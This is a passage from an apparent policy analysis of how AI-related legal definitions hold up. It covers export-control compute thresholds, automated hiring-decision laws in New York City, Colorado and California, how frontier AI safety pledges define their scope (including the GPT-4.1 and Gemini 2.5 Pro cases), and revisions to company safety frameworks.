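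Officials later replaced the measure with one that gives different weights to different kinds of processor. In September 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) raised the main limit from 8 to 12.5 trillion weighted operations per second. That is nearly 2,000 times the 2001 figure, though the comparison is rough because the measure changed. Two related limits were again well below the main one. The Bureau raised the first, on software, from 1 to 6 trillion, and the second, in a licence exemption, from 2 to 12.5 trillion "because of technological advances".

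Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the new limit in December 2015. US law required the President to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for certain countries, and President Obama did so in June 2016. The rule took effect that September, nine months after the international agreement. Such a delay matters more for a limit meant to track the largest AI models than for one that only needs to stay above ordinary office computers.

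The precedent shows that a threshold can stay useful for decades if officials have both the duty and the power to revise it. But export officials mostly raised the threshold, which was easy. A licence requirement achieved little once anyone could buy a fast computer from another country, and manufacturers were glad to see it go. Raising a compute threshold for AI would also release companies from their duties, even if their models were as dangerous as before. To keep covering a fixed level of danger, a state would have to lower the threshold and impose duties on companies that had none, probably over their objections.

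## Laws on automated decisions: when a definition by function also leaves a gap

Laws on automated decisions regulate software by the job it does, such as screening job applicants or approving loans. They do not need a compute threshold, because the same rule covers small and large programs that do the same job. These laws are a test of whether defining software by function is safer than defining it by technology. Three American examples, from New York City, Colorado and California, work well with new techniques. But in New York City and California, a company can take its software outside the law by giving a person a bigger part in the decision.

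### New York City's hiring law

In late 2021, New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which regulates the "automated employment decision tool". The law defines this as "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. To count, the process must issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and an employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates, but the law does not forbid them to use a biased tool.

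The list of techniques is broad enough to include logistic regression, which caused trouble under the EU's definition. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rule, nearly narrowed the list. In an earlier version, a technique counted only if its developers had refined it through cross-validation (testing a model repeatedly on data held back from training) or with separate training and testing data. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the proposed definition overemphasized deep learning, when most hiring tools work on structured CV data. Data & Society wanted the rule to cover any algorithmic scoring, however it was built. The department dropped the requirement from the final rule in April 2023, according to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools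 Law*.

The department did not widen the part about human discretion. Under the final rule, as Perkins Coie sets it out, a tool "substantially" assists or replaces discretion only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies solely on the tool's output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

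Data & Society had warned about this too. With most tools on the market, software sorts and scores the applicants, and people make the final decision. The institute suspected that most job seekers who received a score would have no protection, and it did not think the council had intended this.

### The same software at two employers

Suppose two employers buy the same program, which scores every application from 0 to 100. The first employer rejects everyone who scores below 70. It relies solely on the score at that stage, so the law applies, even if a manager later interviews everyone else.

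The second employer has a recruiter read every application. The recruiter averages the program's score, a mark for experience and a mark for a writing sample, all weighted equally. The law does not apply because the score does not outweigh any other mark and cannot override the recruiter's decision. This employer does not have to have the program audited or tell applicants about it.

An applicant can still lose the job because of the program. The journalist Hilke Schellmann has described a hiring tool that downgraded CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). If the program in the example took 30 points off for that word, the applicant's average at the second employer would fall by 10 points, enough to lose a close contest.

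The test about weight also gives odd results because it depends only on how the criteria rank by weight. A score that counts for 12% of the total is covered if eleven other criteria count for 8% each, but a score that counts for 49% is not covered if a single other criterion counts for 51%.

Employers decide these weights themselves. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that a job seeker could meet the same vendor's tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one, depending on how each employer describes its internal process. However, keeping a recruiter involved does not always exempt an employer. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the score could still have outweighed everything else.

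### What employers published, and what the state's auditors found

*Null Compliance* reports the first large check on the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

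The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some might not use such a tool, or might have decided that their tool was outside the definition. Others might have sent the notice by email, or put the audit somewhere the students did not find. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty, since researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest fail to. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place within about four months after enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

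Some evidence does suggest that the definition contributed to the low count. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. But the paper does not report how many of the 23 used no tool and how many used one alongside a recruiter, so we can't tell how much of the low count the definition explains.

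Other employers seem to have disobeyed the law. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a system the law covered and then declined to publish the results. These clients were not using a gap in the definition, but they may have feared lawsuits. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6, and under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, any ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market fail this test. The maximum fine for ignoring the law for a year was about $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

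A missing audit can even mean that the law had an effect. One company told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 is better evidence about enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), and the auditors called the department's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had received only two complaints about these tools (Hoodline, 2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

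The 17 potential violations suggest that the definition was not the only problem, because the auditors thought the law might apply in those cases even under the department's narrow rule. The department was also poorly equipped. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the commissioner, told the council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first".

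Still, the definition makes enforcement harder. An inspector can see from a website that an audit is missing, but the weight an employer gives to a score would appear only in the employer's own files, and the employer may not have recorded it. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists. According to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

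Enforcement is now likely to improve. The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, and it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff and a bigger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspections would put pressure on the first employer in the example but would not affect the second, which has not broken the law.

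The second employer is still subject to discrimination law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. She adds that the Trump administration is attacking the part of this law that deals with unequal effects. A rejected applicant would also find it hard to bring a case without the information an audit provides.

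### Colorado's change from "AI systems" to automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a much broader law on "high-risk" AI systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it with rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

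| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate outputs, such as scores or recommendations, that help in a decision about someone |
| Part in the decision | Makes the decision, or is a substantial factor that could alter the outcome | Is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
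| Areas of life | Education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and legal services | The same, without legal services |
| Calculators, databases and similar tools | Exempt unless they are a substantial factor in such a decision | Exempt |
| Spreadsheets | Exempt on the same condition | Exempt if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models |

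Lawyers have generally called the new law narrower. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) contrasts it with treating "every AI-adjacent business tool as a high-risk system". That overstates the scope of the 2024 law, which also applied only to systems that played a substantial part in important decisions. The new law reduces companies' duties more than it reduces the range of systems covered. The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. The new one mainly requires them to provide notices and explanations, keep records, and let people correct their data and ask for a human review.

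The new definition of the technology is broader in one respect. Suppose a lender's program awards points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, using numbers a manager made up. Under the 2024 wording, the lender could have argued that the program did not infer anything, as companies can under the EU's definition. The program only has to compute a score from personal data to meet the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Borrowers judged by hand-written rules have therefore gained coverage, or at least a much stronger claim to it.

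People seeking legal services have lost this protection. Some patients probably have too, because the act exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from most of its duties, except when they act as employers. The effect on job applicants is mixed. The act covers the second employer in the New York example, because a score that counts for a third of the total is more than trivial and can change who gets the job. But it exempts a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review.

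That exemption could matter a great deal now that recruiters can ask a chatbot to condense each of 300 applications into a paragraph. A summary that mentions a two-year gap in employment but omits the reason may determine whether the applicant gets an interview, even though it contains no score. A separate exemption for summaries in the same act applies only if the system produces no score, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. The broader exemption has no such condition, so lawyers could disagree about which one applies to a slanted summary.

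The exemption for spreadsheets also makes a function-based law depend on the names of techniques again. The status of a spreadsheet whose credit formula came from a logistic regression is unclear, as it is in the EU. The exemption would cover a spreadsheet built on a future method that nobody calls machine learning, as long as a person still had to analyse the results.

Unlike New York City, Colorado does not let an employer avoid the law just by involving a person. Instead, people who have had a bad result can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The attorney general can also issue rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions. For example, a rule might presume that a score influenced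 the decision whenever the recruiter saw it first.

Colorado rewrote its law before the law had applied to anyone, so the old definition was never tested in practice, and the rewrite was not a response to AI outgrowing it. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Holland & Knight (2026) describe later pressure from a presidential order in December 2025 that singled out the law as excessive, and from an AI developer's lawsuit in April 2026, which the Justice Department joined.

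### California's narrower version of the same term

The California Privacy Protection Agency also uses the term ADMT, but for a much smaller group of tools. Its rules, which the agency's board approved in July 2025, entitle people to learn how a company uses ADMT in significant decisions and, in some cases, to opt out. The agency defines ADMT as any technology that runs computations on personal information to replace, or "substantially replace", a person's decision.

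The agency defines "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement", although the phrase sounds as if it allows for some. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

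Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. The agency removed "facilitate" and stopped applying the ADMT duties to companies merely because they profile people for behavioural advertising. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links the cuts to worries about stifling the state's AI industry, which Governor Gavin Newsom had raised with the agency. It says the changes give businesses more flexibility.

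Advocates objected before the rules were final. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* predicted that companies would claim that people were monitoring their decisions when the monitoring was "in name only". By then the agency had 575 pages of comments from the latest consultation, and its attorney told the board that no more changes were needed. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that board member Alastair Mactaggart wanted to end the uncertainty for businesses and said the board could return to anything that proved unworkable.

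The conditions on human involvement partly answer Consumer Watchdog's objection, since a manager who approves every recommendation without looking at anything else would not count as involved. But it is hard to check whether a company meets them. A recruiter needs about 83 hours to review 1,000 applications at five minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. The definition sets no minimum review time, and the company's records might look the same in both cases.

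California's wording should last very well as techniques change. An article in the National Law Review notes that it covers basic rule-based credit scoring and even a spreadsheet, if the company uses them in place of human judgement. Another article there advises companies that they can use the same technologies without falling under the definition, and so avoid the compliance work, as long as people are sufficiently involved.

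### Who decides how much the human does

The three laws treat the same hiring practices quite differently.

| How the employer decides | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone who scores below 70 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter reads every application; the score is a third of the total | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, if the recruiter meets the agency's conditions |
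| Recruiter sees only the score and nearly always follows it | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Chatbot summarises the applications; recruiter reads only the summaries | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |

In the first three cases, it makes no difference whether the score comes from a hand-tuned statistical model or the newest neural network. To that extent, the argument for function-based definitions holds up. But the recruiter's part in the decision is what matters, and the employer can change that in an afternoon, without buying new software or waiting for a better technique.

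The chatbot is the one case where new technology makes the wording hard to apply. New York's council wrote its definition in 2021, when hiring software typically produced scores and rankings, and a written summary is not obviously a "simplified output" of that kind. The OECD added "content" to its list of outputs to deal with a similar problem. Colorado's general definition would have covered summaries, since it includes any "other information" used to assist a decision, but legislators chose to exempt them.

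That choice supports the best defence of these laws: a line based on human involvement is a policy decision rather than an outdated definition. California officials considered a broader draft and rejected it. Less than a year later, Colorado legislators drew the line elsewhere for the same technology. California's choice is also defensible. If a recruiter actually reads each application and can disagree with the software, applicants already have part of the protection the rules are meant to provide. A company that hires more recruiters to stay outside the rules has arguably done what the agency wanted.

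The defence is weaker for New York City. The council wrote "substantially assist or replace", but the department read "assist" so narrowly that it adds little to "replace". An employer can satisfy the department's test by adjusting percentages, whether or not the recruiter pays more attention to any candidate. Judged by the council's own words, the department's definition was too narrow from the start. It had not gone out of date, because hiring software already worked alongside recruiters when the department wrote its rule, and Data & Society had told the department so.

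The department could probably cover the second employer with a new rule, without a new law, because "substantially assist" is broad enough to include a score that counts for a third of the total.

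## Voluntary pledges that covered only the "frontier"

In 2023 and 2024, AI developers signed safety pledges that included promises to test models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. These promises apply only to "frontier" models, and no outside body decides which models those are. Developers have therefore had even more control over the scope of their pledges than New York employers have over the scope of the city's hiring law, which an employer can avoid by changing the weight it gives to a score.

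### Where "frontier AI" came from

The term "frontier" moved from research into policy in July 2023, largely through the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues used it for "highly capable foundation models" that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. They left out narrow models, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better.

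The paper's test was therefore how dangerous a model could be, not how it ranked against others. But nobody could reliably tell in advance which models would be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with those that advance the state of the art. They expected that once researchers had found dangerous models, regulators could also look for training runs likely to produce similar ones "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance". They called frontier AI "a dynamic category" and admitted that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

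The scope clause of the first pledge went by how powerful a model was compared with others, and did not mention danger. The Biden administration announced the pledge on 21 July 2023, about two weeks after the paper appeared, with commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models.

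### The White House clause and its two baselines

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Where they concern particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than any "currently released". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the released models. This limit applies to five of the eight commitments, including those on testing, protecting model weights and publishing safety reports.

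The clause excluded every model then on the market. It also excluded new models that were only as good as GPT-4, as Tim Fist pointed out in a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also said that the pledge would apply only to the next generation of models.

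Whether later generations are covered is less clear, because "current" can mean two things. If it means July 2023, the baseline is fixed at roughly the level of GPT-4, and almost every large model since then is covered. If it means the day a company releases a new model, the baseline rises with each advance, and a model is covered only if it is more powerful than everything already on the market.

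Suppose the best model available scores 75 on some set of tests. Three companies then release models in March, April and May, and each scores 80. The pledge covers all three models under the fixed baseline, but only the March model under the moving one, because the other two just equal it. Yet if the March model could help someone make a nerve agent, the others probably could too. The moving baseline would also give a company a reason to let a rival release first.

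The fixed baseline has a different drawback. Two years later, when the best models score 95, it would still cover a small, cheap model that scores 76. That might be too broad for a licensing law, but the pledge only commits signers to things like testing and a public report, so the burden would be modest.

The fixed reading fits the text slightly better, since the drafters had little reason to name GPT-4 if newer models would soon replace it as the comparison. But the word "frontier" suggests a threshold that moves, and journalists have read the clause that way. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes it as covering models more powerful than the state of the art "at the time".

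Whether the pledge covers OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released on 14 April 2025, depends on whether the baseline is fixed or moving. The pledge clearly covers it if the baseline was fixed in 2023, because GPT-4.1 scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both successors of GPT-4, according to *GPT-4.1* (Willison, 2025). If the baseline moves, the pledge does not cover it, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available and led a test of long conversations on which GPT-4.1's results were middling, according to *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (Mowshowitz, 2025).

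Even with a fixed baseline, people can disagree about what "overall" means. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version, scored 80.1% on a test of general knowledge and 50.3% on one of graduate-level science. The original GPT-4 had scored about 86% on the first and under 40% on the second. Whether nano is "overall more powerful" than GPT-4 depends on how much weight each test gets, which the pledge doesn't specify.

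In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested regulating only models that exceed the most capable ones already shown to lack dangerous abilities. That baseline would rise when somebody had evidence that a model was safe, which is a better reason to raise it than a company putting a model on sale. They also warned that a new model might look weaker on paper than a safe one, for example because it used less compute, but still be riskier because of a better algorithm.

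### A different baseline for the next eight companies

Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The scope clause changed at the same time. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the pledge now covered any model more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model".

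The likely reason is that most of the new signatories were well behind GPT-4. Under the July wording, especially if the baseline kept moving, such a company could have signed the pledge without ever releasing a model it covered. Comparing each company with itself avoided this.

The new wording can be looser than the old for a leading company. If "current" means current on the day of release, a company that already has one very powerful model can release any number of slightly less powerful ones without the pledge covering them, even if they are better than anything a rival sells.

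### "Match or exceed" in the Seoul commitments

The governments of Britain and South Korea announced a second major pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, and the UK government (2024) had added more to its list by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all its references to AI models mean frontier models only.

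The Seoul commitments use the word "match", which avoids the worst problem with the White House clause. In the example of three models that each score 80, the commitments cover all three, however the baseline is read. But it is still unclear what date the baseline refers to. If "the most advanced models" are those of May 2024, the baseline is about the level of GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 is covered. If they are the most advanced at the time of release, GPT-4.1 probably isn't covered.

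This is only probable because the definition does not say how many capabilities a model must match. GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens at once, which few models could do, but it was weaker at reasoning. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in almost the same words but adds a compute threshold, so a developer cannot settle the question just by choosing a favourable comparison.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, five days after the first White House announcement. Its current definition of a frontier model, quoted by Rijo, is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". A model can therefore qualify even if it only equals its newest rivals or falls a little short of them. This baseline keeps rising, so old and weak models drop out. GPT-4.1 would almost certainly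 have qualified, because it only had to beat models from before mid-April 2024.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is easier to classify. When Google released the model in late March 2025, the company said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which would make it a frontier model under any of these definitions.

| Scope clause | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| White House, baseline fixed in July 2023 | Covered | Covered |
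| White House, moving baseline | Not covered | Covered |
| White House, September 2023 version, moving baseline | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Seoul, baseline fixed in May 2024 | Covered | Covered |
| Seoul, moving baseline | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Frontier Model Forum, 12-month delay | Almost certainly covered | Covered |

### OpenAI and GPT-4.1

Leading developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

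That comparison was slightly premature, because the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 came out. This makes little difference to the pledges, since other models on the market were already better overall. But it shows that a company can choose the comparison freely when it also sets the release dates.

OpenAI's earlier practice is harder to reconcile with the explanation. In February 2025 it published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, even though its tests had found no significant increase in risk over existing models. Two months later it published no comparable document for a model that was better at coding.

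Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought GPT-4.1 added very little risk, given what was already available. But he objected to the precedent of a launch in which he could find no mention of safety, not even confirmation that OpenAI had run its usual tests. He also argued that a cheaper and faster model can create new risks without being more capable, by making some kinds of misuse practical or profitable. None of the definitions in these pledges includes price or speed.

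OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, wrote that the model brought no new ways of interacting and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", so the safety considerations, though substantial, were "different from frontier models" (Windows Report, *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*). OpenAI also opened a website with safety results for its models (McKay, *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*).

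Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* that GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 and the small, older GPT-4o mini on one test of how well a model resists advanced attempts to get round its safeguards. Businesses that had been building products on GPT-4.1 since April would have wanted to know that. But the result is not evidence that a dangerous model escaped scrutiny, because someone who wanted help with a weapon would presumably have got more from a stronger model, if they could get past its safeguards.

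OpenAI did not cite either pledge's definition in the statements that journalists quoted. If it had, the moving baseline would have given it a reasonable defence. For about a month, businesses were using a model that had no published safety results.

### Google and the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published no model card when it first released Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the grounds that this version was "experimental". It could not say that the model was behind the frontier, because it had just advertised it as the best. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. According to Techsoma, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the company was still working out how to release these models to get the most useful feedback.

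On 2 April, Google DeepMind told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A six-page model card came out about three weeks after the release. In a May update, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June, three months after people started using the model.

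In the White House pledge, companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and an experimental version that the public can use is a public release in the ordinary sense. But neither that pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for the reports, and the Seoul commitments also let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", which is a defensible claim on the wording alone.

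Critics replied that a late report defeats the purpose. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared Google's approach to selling a car or plane and checking its safety afterwards.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model, and to commit to a timetable for its reports. Their request addressed the main problem, which was the meaning of "release" rather than "frontier".

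The lawmakers also complained that Google would not confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had been among the testers. So people outside the company had examined the model, but Google had published less than the government had seen.

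The experimental label does not explain every missing model card. Techsoma noted that Gemini 2.0 Flash also had none in April, although Google had made it generally available in February. A model can also stay experimental permanently. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Under the practice Gülen describes, Google would never have had to write a technical report on it.

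### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House pledge. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers, and applied them to all 16 signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024). They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

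The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months earlier. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Protection of model weights scored lowest of all the commitments, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the scores reported for individual companies. A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the pledge did not require companies to publish what they were doing, apart from the commitment on public reporting, and secrecy about security can be sensible.

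Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 passed automatically because they did not make models that produce either.

The study provides little evidence about models that a company places outside the frontier. When an indicator concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues assessed the company's flagship, partly because the September 2023 clause refers to a company's most advanced model. A missing report on a secondary model like GPT-4.1 would probably not have lowered OpenAI's score, even if the study had covered 2025. The study's evidence also ends three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

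Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilment, tailor duties to each kind of company, and require public evidence, such as a report after six months. Pledges should also specify which models they cover, because a company could otherwise publish complete evidence about every model it calls "frontier" and still leave out the one people are worried about.

### Whether the pledges still apply in 2026

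The White House commitments have no end date. The companies said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Wang and colleagues note that President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the commitments.

California's SB 53 may have begun to replace the voluntary pledges. A company that must now publish basic facts about its frontier models could argue that its promise to publish reports has lapsed. The argument is weaker for promises that SB 53 does not cover, such as labelling AI-generated images. It is also debatable whether one state's law is the kind of regulation the companies meant, since the White House was then talking about legislation in Congress.

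The Seoul commitments mention neither regulation nor an end date. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute questioned their future after the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, where speakers emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. Google still considered itself bound by them that August, when it answered the British lawmakers. But neither pledge created a body to record who has stopped following it, so a company could abandon either one without anybody announcing it.

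The old argument about baselines matters much less for models that SB 53 covers. OpenAI could not avoid the law's reporting duty for a new model like GPT-4.1 by pointing out that o3 is better. The duty would depend only on whether the training had used more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used to train GPT-4.1.

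## Company safety frameworks whose terms the company can redefine

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

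A safety framework names a capability, sets a threshold for it, provides for a test, and states what the company must do if a model reaches the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one capability is helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The threshold is significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. To test this, a company might ask science graduates to plan a harmless but comparable procedure, half of them with the model's help, and compare the results. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must maintain protections such as filters that block dangerous answers.

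The company sets the terms at every step and can rewrite them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework up to April 2026. OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025 and was preparing another in August 2026. Some of the early wording was unworkable, so a rewrite doesn't necessarily weaken a company's commitments.

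### When to test again

Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles the number of operations and finds an algorithm that makes each one twice as effective, effective compute grows fourfold. The state laws on frontier models count only raw operations.

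The tests also had to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level of effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger a warning from 100 units. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come at 396, still below 600, so the company would get its warning in time.

This required Anthropic to measure the sixfold buffer, which it could not do. Looking back on the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It also finished one round of tests three days late. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

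| Version | What triggered a new assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Release of a model that Anthropic determines is "significantly more capable"; a determination that an internal model poses significantly greater risks; and a general risk report every three to six months |

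The company corrected a bad measure when it dropped the sixfold buffer. It also loosened a requirement by extending the interval between tests, but for a plausible reason, since rushed testers can miss what a model can do.

The removal of the fourfold trigger is harder to judge. Effective compute is difficult to calculate for a model like DeepSeek's R1, which gained a lot from a little reinforcement learning, so a trigger based directly on capability suits newer methods better. But under the old trigger, outsiders could at least argue about whether effective compute had grown fourfold. Now an extra analysis is due only if Anthropic itself determines that the new model is significantly more capable. The regular risk reports partly make up for this, because Anthropic has to publish them on schedule whatever it thinks of its latest model.

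### Persuasion out, manipulation in

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced these to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, and some kinds of autonomy, into new "research categories", which it studies but has not set thresholds for. It dropped persuasion from the framework.

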